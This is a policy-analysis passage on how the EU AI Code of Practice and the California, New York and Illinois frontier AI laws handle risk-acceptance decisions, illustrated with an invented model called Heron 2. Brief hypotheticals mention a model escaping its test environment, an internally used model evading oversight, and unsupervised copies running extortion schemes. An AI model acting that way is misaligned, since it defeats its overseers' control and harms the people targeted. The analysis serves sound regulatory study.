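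### Giving reasons for the decision

Before Heron 2 goes on sale, the company writes a Model Report to explain to the AI Office how it assessed this particular model. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For Heron 2, it might list these:

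- Novices complete more than 85% of the steps in a later study.
- Somebody publishes a reliable way around the biology filter.
- Someone steals the weights.
- The company connects the model to automated laboratory equipment.

This is one of the more useful requirements in the Code because it makes the company commit to what would change its mind while it still believes the model is safe. Its value depends on how specific the conditions are, since the AI Office would learn almost nothing from a condition like "a material change in the risk".

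The Code of Practice also requires the Model Report to compare the risks with safeguards in place to those when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A large difference shows that the judgment that the risks are acceptable depends heavily on the safeguards. The company must also supply the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the results.

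The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. But it must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report can omit the detailed test results, so the AI Office may have the company's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks. The Code has no step for the AI Office to approve the model before release.

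### When the company must reopen the case

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for judging the risk acceptable has been materially undermined. These grounds include a condition listed in the report coming true, a material change in what the model can do or how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. The Code requires the company to repeat the full assessment rather than only edit the report.

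How quickly the company must act depends on the cause. If it decides four months after release to let Heron 2 control laboratory robots, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the feature, because the change is deliberate. If an outsider publishes a way around the filter, the company only has to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time", and Heron 2 can stay on the market in the meantime if its risks remain acceptable. If they don't, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

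A developer may also have to reconsider its argument after an incident at another company, because the Code counts serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model", whoever developed it. If a competitor's model with comparable abilities escaped its test environment, Heron 2's developer would have to ask whether its own argument still held. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

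To notice these changes, the company must monitor the model after release and give outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July meeting that analyzing how people use a model can add to what a company learned from testing before release.

The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one for every identified risk.

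### How a new model can inherit an old judgment

Suppose the company now builds Heron 2 Lite, a smaller and cheaper model with the same safeguards as Heron 2. Appendix 2 of the Code lets the company treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" and skip some of the work.

Heron 2 must first qualify as a safe reference model. It qualifies if a full assessment found its risks acceptable, the AI Office has its Model Report, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics. Under the Code, a company counts as having this visibility into its own models, and into any other model if it has everything it needs to do a full assessment itself, including the weights. A company with less information about another company's model would have to justify treating that information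 as sufficient.

Heron 2 Lite then has to pass three tests for each risk:

1. The company, having looked for new risks, doesn't foresee a materially different scenario.
2. The new model scores no higher than Heron 2 on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company can ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in risk.

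The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison, and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

If Heron 2 Lite passes, the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it passes for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates and may not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The Code still requires the company to decide whether Heron 2 Lite is acceptable, but the company can argue mostly that Heron 2 was acceptable and the new model is no worse.

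This is reasonable for a model that really is weaker, and it makes the overall judgment easier. If each separate risk is no higher than before, and the risks interact in the same way, the total should be no higher either, and the company can conclude this without calculating the total.

But the comparison can fail if many more people use the new model. Heron 2 Lite might score slightly lower on every benchmark but attract ten times as many users because it is cheap. More people would then try to misuse it, and more people in distress would talk to it, but benchmarks wouldn't measure either increase. The Code lists the number of users as a source of risk, so a careful company would consider it under the third test, though it could be overlooked.

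Small increases could also add up. If five successive models each scored one point higher than the last, the fifth would score five points above Heron 2, even though each increase looked unimportant. The Code's wording seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On that reading, those models can't serve as reference models, so the company must compare every new model with Heron 2.

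Models released before the chapter's publication on July 10, 2025 can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This makes them a weaker starting point, because a company could accept a new model's risks by comparing it with a model whose risks nobody had formally judged acceptable. This option matters less as models improve, since a new frontier model will usually outscore anything from before that date, but it remains useful to companies releasing smaller models.

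If Heron 2 loses its status as a safe reference model, perhaps after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another reference model for Heron 2 Lite or complete everything it skipped.

The official version of the Code requires only "relevant" benchmarks. The unofficial copy kept by Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of the drafting group, in *Code of Practice* requires the benchmarks to measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. Zacherl tells readers to rely on the official version where the two differ.

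### Changes since July 2025

The European Commission's page for the Code still presents the version published on July 10, 2025. A regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't affect the acceptance determination. They mainly concern high-risk AI systems, the labeling of AI-generated content and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

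The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the drafters had asked for a similar schedule and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The European Commission instead says it will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and that they can withdraw at any time. A company that disliked a stricter version of Measure 4.1 could therefore decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act by other means.

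## How does the Code say the overall risk should be worked out?

The EU Code of Practice does not say how to work out the overall risk. It requires criteria for each separate risk, but has no formula, scale or criterion for the whole. It also doesn't make clear whether the overall risk is a distinct quantity or just a name for the separate risks taken together. The drafters added the reference to overall risk only after three published drafts. By then they had removed several provisions that would have made risks easier to combine.

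### What the Code provides for a single risk

Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, but it lets them use a different format for each risk. The developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the previous section, could rate manipulation risk as "moderate", place loss of control in a matrix with "unlikely" probability and "high" severity, and estimate cyber offence risk as a range in euros. Each estimate would comply, but nobody could rank the three or add them up. The Code doesn't require an estimate for the model as a whole.

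Even for a single risk, the estimate is only loosely connected to the decision. The company normally decides using tiers, and the model's tier determines which safeguards it needs. This procedure doesn't have to include probability or severity.

The two results can therefore conflict. Suppose Heron 2 has every safeguard that tier 3 requires, but the company still estimates the biology risk as "high". The company must take the estimate into account, but the Code has no rule for which result should prevail. The final text omits the third draft's requirement that companies be able to compare the estimates with their acceptance criteria.

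A lookup table is also a crude way to combine evidence about a single risk. If Heron 2's filter is slightly weaker than planned but the company's vetting of customers is stricter, the table doesn't give a risk level unless the company included that combination in advance. Appendix 3, on evaluations, tells the company to consider how far its safeguards work as planned, how far people have got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change, but it doesn't explain how to turn those findings into a level of risk. It also calls for evaluation teams with a "holistic" understanding of the particular risk they are testing, not of the model's overall risk.

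Appendix 4, on security, comes closer to a rule for combining security measures. It lists objectives, such as preventing people from copying the weights to unmanaged devices and keeping hostile employees away from them, and pairs each with a measure. A company can replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same objective, so excellent encryption can't make up for a lack of background checks. But this rule covers only protection against theft and sabotage of the model, and a company that follows it still doesn't know how much risk remains.

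### Where the method stops

The phrase "overall systemic risk" appears three times in the final text by Samwald and colleagues, all in Measure 4.1. It is used in the company's duties to describe how it will use its criteria, to justify that use, and to determine whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code requires tiers or other criteria for each identified risk, but none for the overall risk. Likewise, the safety margin must be appropriate for "the systemic risk", in the singular, so the company doesn't have to allow for mistakes in combining several risks.

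A company that tried to fill this gap would find that the categories overlap. Suppose someone uses Heron 2 to break into a laboratory's control system and causes the release of a pathogen. This is both a cyberattack and a biological accident, and the latter falls under the Code's CBRN category. The company would overstate the total risk if it counted the scenario under both categories and added them up, and understate it if each team assumed that the other had counted it. The Code says that its broad types of risk sometimes overlap, but it has no rule for assigning a scenario to one of them.

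Measure 4.1 contrasts the overall risk with "each identified systemic risk", which suggests that "overall" means a total across kinds of harm. It could conceivably mean a total across versions of a model instead, since the glossary generally requires a company to consider all the versions that "in aggregate" create the risk.

The requirement is also weaker for a particular model than for the company's framework. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify why "the systemic risks" are acceptable, but doesn't mention the overall risk. The AI Office could therefore receive a general argument that the company's criteria keep overall risk acceptable, but no argument about the overall risk of Heron 2. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and provide them on request, so the AI Office could get the missing reasoning only by asking for it.

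### Two readings of "overall"

On what might be called the pass-all reading, the overall risk is acceptable whenever every separate risk is acceptable. On the whole-model reading, the overall risk is an additional quantity that can be too high even when every separate risk is acceptable.

The procedure in Measure 4.1 supports the pass-all reading. The company applies its criteria "to each identified systemic risk" and uses the results to determine whether the separate risks and the overall risk are acceptable. The measure describes no additional step for assessing the total. Measure 4.2 also uses the plural, allowing a company to proceed if "the systemic risks" are acceptable, and Article 55 of the AI Act likewise refers to "systemic risks". The exemptions for similarly safe models also work risk by risk, with no comparison of totals.

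The main argument for the whole-model reading is that the phrase would otherwise add nothing. If "overall" only meant that every risk had passed, the drafters could have stopped after "each identified systemic risk". Lawyers usually presume that each phrase in a legal text adds meaning, and the drafters used this one three times. Product-safety law similarly distinguishes separate risks from an overall risk, so the drafters may have borrowed the pairing deliberately.

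Measure 4.2 refers back to the determination under Measure 4.1, which includes the overall risk, so the plural in Measure 4.2 is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company that found each separate risk acceptable but the overall risk unacceptable could not plausibly claim to have passed.

Another argument comes from Appendix 1.2.2, which lists characteristics that can help make a risk systemic. One is that the risk is "compounding or cascading", meaning it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. If a cyberattack could lead to the release of a pathogen, a company that studied the two dangers separately might underestimate both. A company that has found such a link must take it into account when determining whether the overall risk is acceptable.

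This argument has limits, because the company could count the harm from the pathogen as part of the severity of the cyberattack and still judge each risk separately. It might also never look for the link. The Code tells companies to analyze these characteristics for the further risks they compile themselves, but the four specified risks, including cyber offence and CBRN, go onto the list without that analysis.

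The whole-model reading is still the better one, mainly because the company must justify how its criteria ensure an acceptable overall risk. On the pass-all reading, the company would have nothing to justify, because the overall risk would be acceptable by definition once each separate risk was. The recitals' instruction to read every measure in light of the Code's aim also supports the whole-model reading.

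The case isn't conclusive, because the phrase could be a careless repetition that the drafters had no time to remove. The AI Act called for a finished Code by May 2, 2025, and they were more than two months late.

On the whole-model reading, a company can still *use* a pass-all rule, as long as it can defend it. The developer of Heron 2 could write that the overall risk is acceptable if every separate risk is, and support this with three arguments:

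- It set the limit for each risk strictly enough to leave room for the others.
- It counted knock-on harms under the risk that starts them.
- It checked for shared weaknesses, such as a single filter that protects against both biological and cyber misuse.

Without arguments like these, the company would have stated a rule but not justified it.

The company could also write a stricter rule without estimating probabilities, such as requiring further board review whenever two or more risks are just below a tier for which no adequate safeguards exist. Another signatory with identical test results might have no such rule and release its model immediately. Both companies could have followed the Code, which makes it hard for the AI Office to object to either decision.

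### How the wording changed

The chairs of the working groups published three drafts before the final version. The table shows how the central provisions changed.

| Version | What the company judges | Form of the estimate | Reasoning it must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Whether systemic risks stay below an "intolerable level" | Probability of harm through each pathway; tiers of severity | Results of the risk assessment, with any cost-benefit analysis used |
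| Second draft, December 2024 | Level of each risk, and the "residual risk posed by the model" | Numbers or words; tiers on a common scale where possible | A "clear chain of reasoning" from evidence to safety claims |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "The systemic risk stemming from" the model | Numbers where possible and appropriate | A "clear chain of reasoning" that the risk is acceptable |
| Final text, July 2025 | "Each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" | Any adequate format | A "detailed justification" that the risks are acceptable |

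The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) outlined "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain safeguards. Companies would sort dangerous capabilities and tendencies into tiers of severity, including at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards. The chairs had not decided what the tiers should be, and asked whether a standard or consensus was emerging.

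This draft had no test for overall risk, but it allowed a company that had met its own conditions for stopping to go ahead on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. Most benefits come from the model as a whole, so a company that weighed them properly would have needed some idea of the total risk. But a company could also have used this provision to justify releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests.

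The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) removed the cost-benefit route and only encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits. It also added a requirement for a clear chain of reasoning between the evidence and the company's safety claims. This is the core of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case doesn't need a common unit of risk, so companies could have used one to argue about the whole model without adding up numbers.

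The second draft also called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. This would have let the AI Office compare one company's cyber risk with another's. A fixed scale for each danger would have been a useful start towards comparing cyber risk with biological risk, but wouldn't have been enough by itself. The company would have compared the "residual risk posed by the model" with tiers written for each separate danger, although the phrase sounds like a judgment on the whole model.

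The chairs deleted the common scale from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) because it contradicted companies' freedom to define their tiers differently. They kept the chain of reasoning and added a preference for numbers, such as the percentage likelihood that a model will cause a given loss in euros through a given risk. A company that estimated every risk this way would at least have had its estimates in one unit.

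A requirement in the third draft may also be the forerunner of the "overall" test. Companies had to describe how they determine, independently of their unacceptable tiers, whether "the systemic risk stemming from a model" is unacceptable. This could mean judging the model as a whole, beyond checking which tiers it reaches. It could also have been meant only to give companies a way to judge risks without tiers, since the same draft made tiers optional for some risks.

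The drafters added the overall risk to the final text but removed the preference for numbers, the chain of reasoning and the judgment made independently of tiers. Companies therefore have to reach a more demanding conclusion with less guidance. A "detailed justification" could still be a safety case, but a company can also write a justification that never connects its findings on different risks.

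### What commenters said

The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and summarized the feedback that led to changes. Some commenters said tiers might not suit every risk. Others said outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so the chairs narrowed the forecasting duty. The changes the chairs made in response gave companies more room to treat risks differently, which makes the risks harder to combine.

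Commenters also objected to a requirement in the first draft that the report a company sent to the AI Office be the same one it used internally to decide on a release. They warned that legal departments might then insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked only for the reasoning used to justify the decision. The concern was reasonable, but the change means the AI Office may see an argument written for a regulator rather than the one that persuaded the company's managers.

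The chairs also dropped numerical performance indicators, several of which they considered easy to game. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A company could have met it by setting all its tiers too high. A formula for overall risk would have the same problem, because companies would choose the figures that go into it.

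The chairs' notes on tiers, estimates and acceptance record no comments about combining risks. The final text has no notes on changes, so it doesn't explain why the drafters added overall risk to the Code.

### Could a method arrive later?

The Code could gain a method for judging overall risk without being amended, because some of its standards change as knowledge improves. A signatory's framework must explain how the company will judge overall risk. The framework must also be at least state of the art, and the company must reassess it at least every 12 months after releasing a model. If researchers developed a credible way to judge overall risk, the framework of a company that ignored it might no longer meet the state-of-the-art standard.

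A company couldn't easily defend its failure to combine risks by pointing out that none of its competitors combines them. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept, but the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Measure 4.1 also requires "appropriate" tiers or other criteria, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Criteria that let the total risk grow unnoticed might not meet that definition.

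No one has the job of deciding when a method has become the state of the art. For evaluations, the second draft relied on what most AI safety researchers would accept. The chairs said the third draft's definition took account of industry consensus and AI Office guidance. The final definition mentions neither, so a company and the AI Office could disagree for a long time about whether a new method counts. A technical standard would help, since according to the recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where they cover the Code's provisions.

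The quickest route is probably guidance from the AI Office. Earlier drafts gave such guidance a direct role in setting the criteria. Under the second draft, companies would have followed it, where available, even on what level of risk is unacceptable. Measure 4.1 no longer ties the criteria to guidance, but the recitals say signatories must still interpret the Code in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act.

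The AI Office's July 2026 advice on marginal-risk clauses addresses one part of the acceptance decision. According to CADE, the advice concerns comparisons with competitors' models and doesn't cover how a company should combine the risks of its own.

The AI Office could give guidance on the overall risk without setting a formula. It could ask each signatory to describe a situation in which every separate risk would be acceptable but the overall risk would not. A signatory that couldn't describe one would have to explain why its criteria rule out such a situation.

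## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws ask for?

The laws of California, New York and Illinois each require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarize its findings when it releases a model. They don't require the developer to judge the model's overall risk, as the EU Code of Practice does without explaining how. Nor do they set a level of risk that is too high. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and New York's law as the legislature first passed it would have set such a level in general terms.

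### What California's framework must describe

California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. Three of them bear directly on the release decision. The developer must describe how it "approaches" these steps:

- defining and assessing thresholds that show whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on the results
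- reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, as part of the decision to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company

The review is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a developer to judge a model's overall risk acceptable, because a company can't decide whether mitigations are adequate without some idea of how much risk it will tolerate. But the law doesn't define adequacy or make release depend on the result of the review. Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the earlier sections, is also a large frontier developer in California, and its review finds the biology filter inadequate. SB 53 wouldn't stop it from releasing the model anyway. The company would break the law only if its own framework ruled out such a release, or if it misrepresented what it had found.

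California's law is more demanding than the EU Code about timing. Under the Code, a company can use a model internally for months before it makes a full determination. A California framework must describe a review that comes before extensive internal use, although the law doesn't define "extensive". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

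A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took under its framework. It doesn't have to contain a conclusion. The developer of Heron 2 could report that novices completed 64% of the laboratory steps and that the filter stopped 96% of dangerous requests, and leave readers to interpret the two figures.

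California's legislators did this on purpose. In the findings that open SB 53, they said their aim was "to create more transparency". They added that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but they didn't make due care a duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation would need.

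### The standard in the vetoed bill

California had considered a much stricter rule. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity.

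SB 1047's test applied to the whole model. "A critical harm" most naturally means any of the harms on the list, so a company that had found its biology risk and its cyber risk tolerable would still have had to ask whether the chance of at least one of them occurring was reasonable. The bill gave no method for answering that question and didn't define "unreasonable". The word comes from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful person would have done in the same position. A developer would have been in the uncomfortable position of predicting how a judge would see its decision, but it would not have had the final say on its own risk.

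The bill also called for an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an assessment of the nature and size of the critical harms the model might cause, and of the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them even if everyone followed it. This was in effect an assessment of residual risk. None of the enacted state laws has an equivalent.

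Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic uses of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky. He didn't mention the prohibition on release. Yet SB 53, which he signed, kept the same compute threshold and dropped the prohibition, the signed statement and an annual audit.

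### How New York lost its release bar

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included most of the company's own use of the model. The developer also had to write a testing procedure that evaluated whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including when somebody misused it, modified it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place to prevent unreasonable risk.

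The test had weaknesses. Like California's bill, it didn't define "unreasonable." A developer could have argued that its model didn't "create" a risk that a competitor's model already posed. Harm caused by a human misusing the model counted only if the developer had been a substantial factor in it, could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. The size of the risk under this test would therefore have depended partly on which safeguards were practical.

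Even so, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could have asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature pass amendments she had negotiated. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes these amendments as bringing the act closer to California's SB 53. The resulting amendment, S. 8828 of March 2026, replaces the whole article with one copied largely from SB 53. When the law takes effect in January 2027, it will not prohibit developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It will require them to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten subjects, which is slightly more than California requires.

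The amended law bars deployment only on administrative grounds. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the state's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York's law doesn't require an outside audit of a developer's compliance. Earlier drafts did, but the final law doesn't, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Developers must still describe how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and report how far those third parties were involved with each model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the duties and gives July 1, 2027 as the effective date, but the text published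 by the New York State Senate contradicts it on both points.

New York could still add requirements through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could plausibly require companies to publish how they combine findings on different risks into a decision, but it would have a much harder time restoring a restriction on releasing models that the legislature had just removed.

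### What an Illinois auditor must examine

The Illinois law shares a "core regulatory template" with California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, takes effect in two stages. Transparency reports, incident reports and the ban on false statements begin on January 1, 2027. Audits and the duty to publish and follow a framework begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Throughout 2027, developers must therefore summarize assessments made under a framework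 that Illinois doesn't yet require. This matters little for companies that already have a framework for California.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
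- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whom it has put in charge and how much authority they have
- the method of the audit, the information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions and a summary, within 30 days of receiving it.

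The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model's risk is acceptable or whether the framework is adequate. Suppose Heron 2's framework requires three named executives to review all the test results and then decide. The auditor can check that the executives met, had the results and recorded a decision. If they followed the procedure but reached a reckless conclusion, the auditor may have no deviation to report. SB 1047 also called for yearly compliance audits, but its requirements included the prohibition on unreasonable risk, so its auditors would have had to judge the risk itself.

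An Illinois auditor might be able to review more than a developer's procedures. Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of compliance with that section arguably includes whether the company's published claims about its risks have adequate support. A developer would probably argue that the audit covers only procedures, and auditors are also limited in what they can test in practice.

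The three laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Level of acceptable risk | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model because of its risk | Only if the developer's framework contains one | Same | Same |
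| Summary of risk assessments at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
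| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

### What the definition of catastrophe leaves out

A company that wanted to judge the total catastrophic risk of its model under these laws would first need to know which harms belong in the total. The three enacted laws share one definition, and it is narrower in an important way than the definitions in the texts they replaced. (Secondary accounts disagree about the property-damage threshold in Illinois, but the enacted statute gives it as more than $1,000,000,000, the same as in the other two states.)

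| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage | Can harm from separate incidents count together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Nothing in the definition prevents it |
| The three enacted laws | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No, the harm must come from a "single incident" |

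Suppose that over a year, copies of Heron 2 running without human oversight carry out 300 extortion schemes against hospitals, each causing $5 million in damage, for a total of $1.5 billion. That could have counted as critical harm under the first version of New York's law. But each scheme falls far below the threshold in the enacted laws, so a company that foresaw this pattern could leave it out of its assessment of catastrophic risk.

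The answer might change if the copies were working together. None of the laws defines "single incident", so a prosecutor could argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, while the company could argue that it is 300. This will probably matter more as companies run models in large teams, since many small actions by many copies can have a common cause, such as a flaw in training.

The single-incident rule means a company doesn't have to add up the harms from separate incidents, but it can still add up their chances. The definition covers an incident by any of three routes (weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and loss of control), so a developer could estimate the chance of at least one such incident, which would be a judgment on the whole model. The singular wording, "a foreseeable and material risk", fits that approach. But the framework provisions refer to "catastrophic risks"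 in the plural, and a company that assesses each route separately also complies.

The choice matters because a risk must be "material" to count as catastrophic under these laws. A company that looks at each route alone and finds each risk too small to be material can conclude that the model poses no catastrophic risk, even though the combined risk might be material.

Other parts of the definition keep some risks out of the total. The list doesn't include large-scale manipulation of voters, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

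Another exemption covers information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot, so the marginal-risk argument that some companies have written into their frameworks doesn't exclude a danger from the definition. A company could still use that argument later, when deciding whether to accept the risk.

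### How a published claim can bind a developer

Because the states can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, the framework's wording matters. Imagine two sentences that the developer of Heron 2 might publish:

- "We will not deploy a model unless we estimate the yearly chance of its contributing to a catastrophic incident at below 1 in 10,000."
- "We will consider a model's overall risk when deciding whether to deploy it."

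If the company uses the more precise sentence, it needs an estimate for the whole model and breaks the law if it releases the model with an estimate of 1 in 2,000. It breaks the law under the vaguer sentence only if nobody considered the overall risk. The laws therefore give a cautious legal department good reason to prefer the vaguer sentence, which may well comply because they require only a description of the company's approach.

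A developer may publish a single framework to meet both the EU Code and state law. The Code requires the developer to describe how it judges overall systemic risk. A state attorney general could treat that description as part of what the developer has promised to follow, at least where the systemic risk is also a catastrophic risk.

The ban on false statements reaches beyond the framework. No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also forbidden to misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Suppose the company writes in its transparency report, "We have determined that Heron 2's overall catastrophic risk is acceptable." It didn't have to say this. Having said it, the company could be in trouble if:

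- executives approved the release before the cyber tests were finished, so that nobody had made the determination
- one risk had failed the company's own criteria, and the report left this out
- the company had assessed each risk separately and never considered them together, despite the word "overall"

The last case is the least certain, since the company could reply that by "overall" it meant only that every separate risk had passed. It is even harder to say whether "acceptable" is true or false, because the word expresses a judgment about how much danger society should bear. An attorney general would do better to challenge the facts behind that judgment.

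The laws exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief with no reasonable basis isn't protected. This reasonableness test has a much smaller role than the one in the abandoned release bars, because a court could examine only whether it was reasonable to say that the risk was acceptable, not whether it was reasonable to take the risk. As long as there is no agreed method for combining risks, a developer can defend many different methods as reasonable. New York's amended law is still stricter on one point than the original, which prohibited only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading.

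A developer can avoid most of this by publishing test results without an acceptance claim, or by changing its framework before a difficult release. The laws don't make clear whether the developer can release a model under the new version during the 30 days allowed for publishing the change. An attorney general could argue that the published framework remains binding until the developer replaces it.

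The penalties are small for large frontier developers. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large ones. Those clauses also don't mention injunctions, although New York's first version did.

An attorney general might learn of a false claim from the people who did the assessment. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That phrase is the closest either law comes to a risk standard, but it only determines when an employee is protected, and doesn't require the company to stop the dangerous activity.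 New York's final law doesn't give employees this protection.

### Newer state bills and federal preemption

Utah considered a similar bill in 2026, HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, intends to bring it back. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, but Levi and colleagues don't count it among the state laws of this type.

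The larger uncertainty is whether federal law will override these state laws, which is known as preemption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and all three frontier laws still stand. But pressure can lead a state to weaken its law without a ruling, as when Colorado replaced a separate AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the suits against it.

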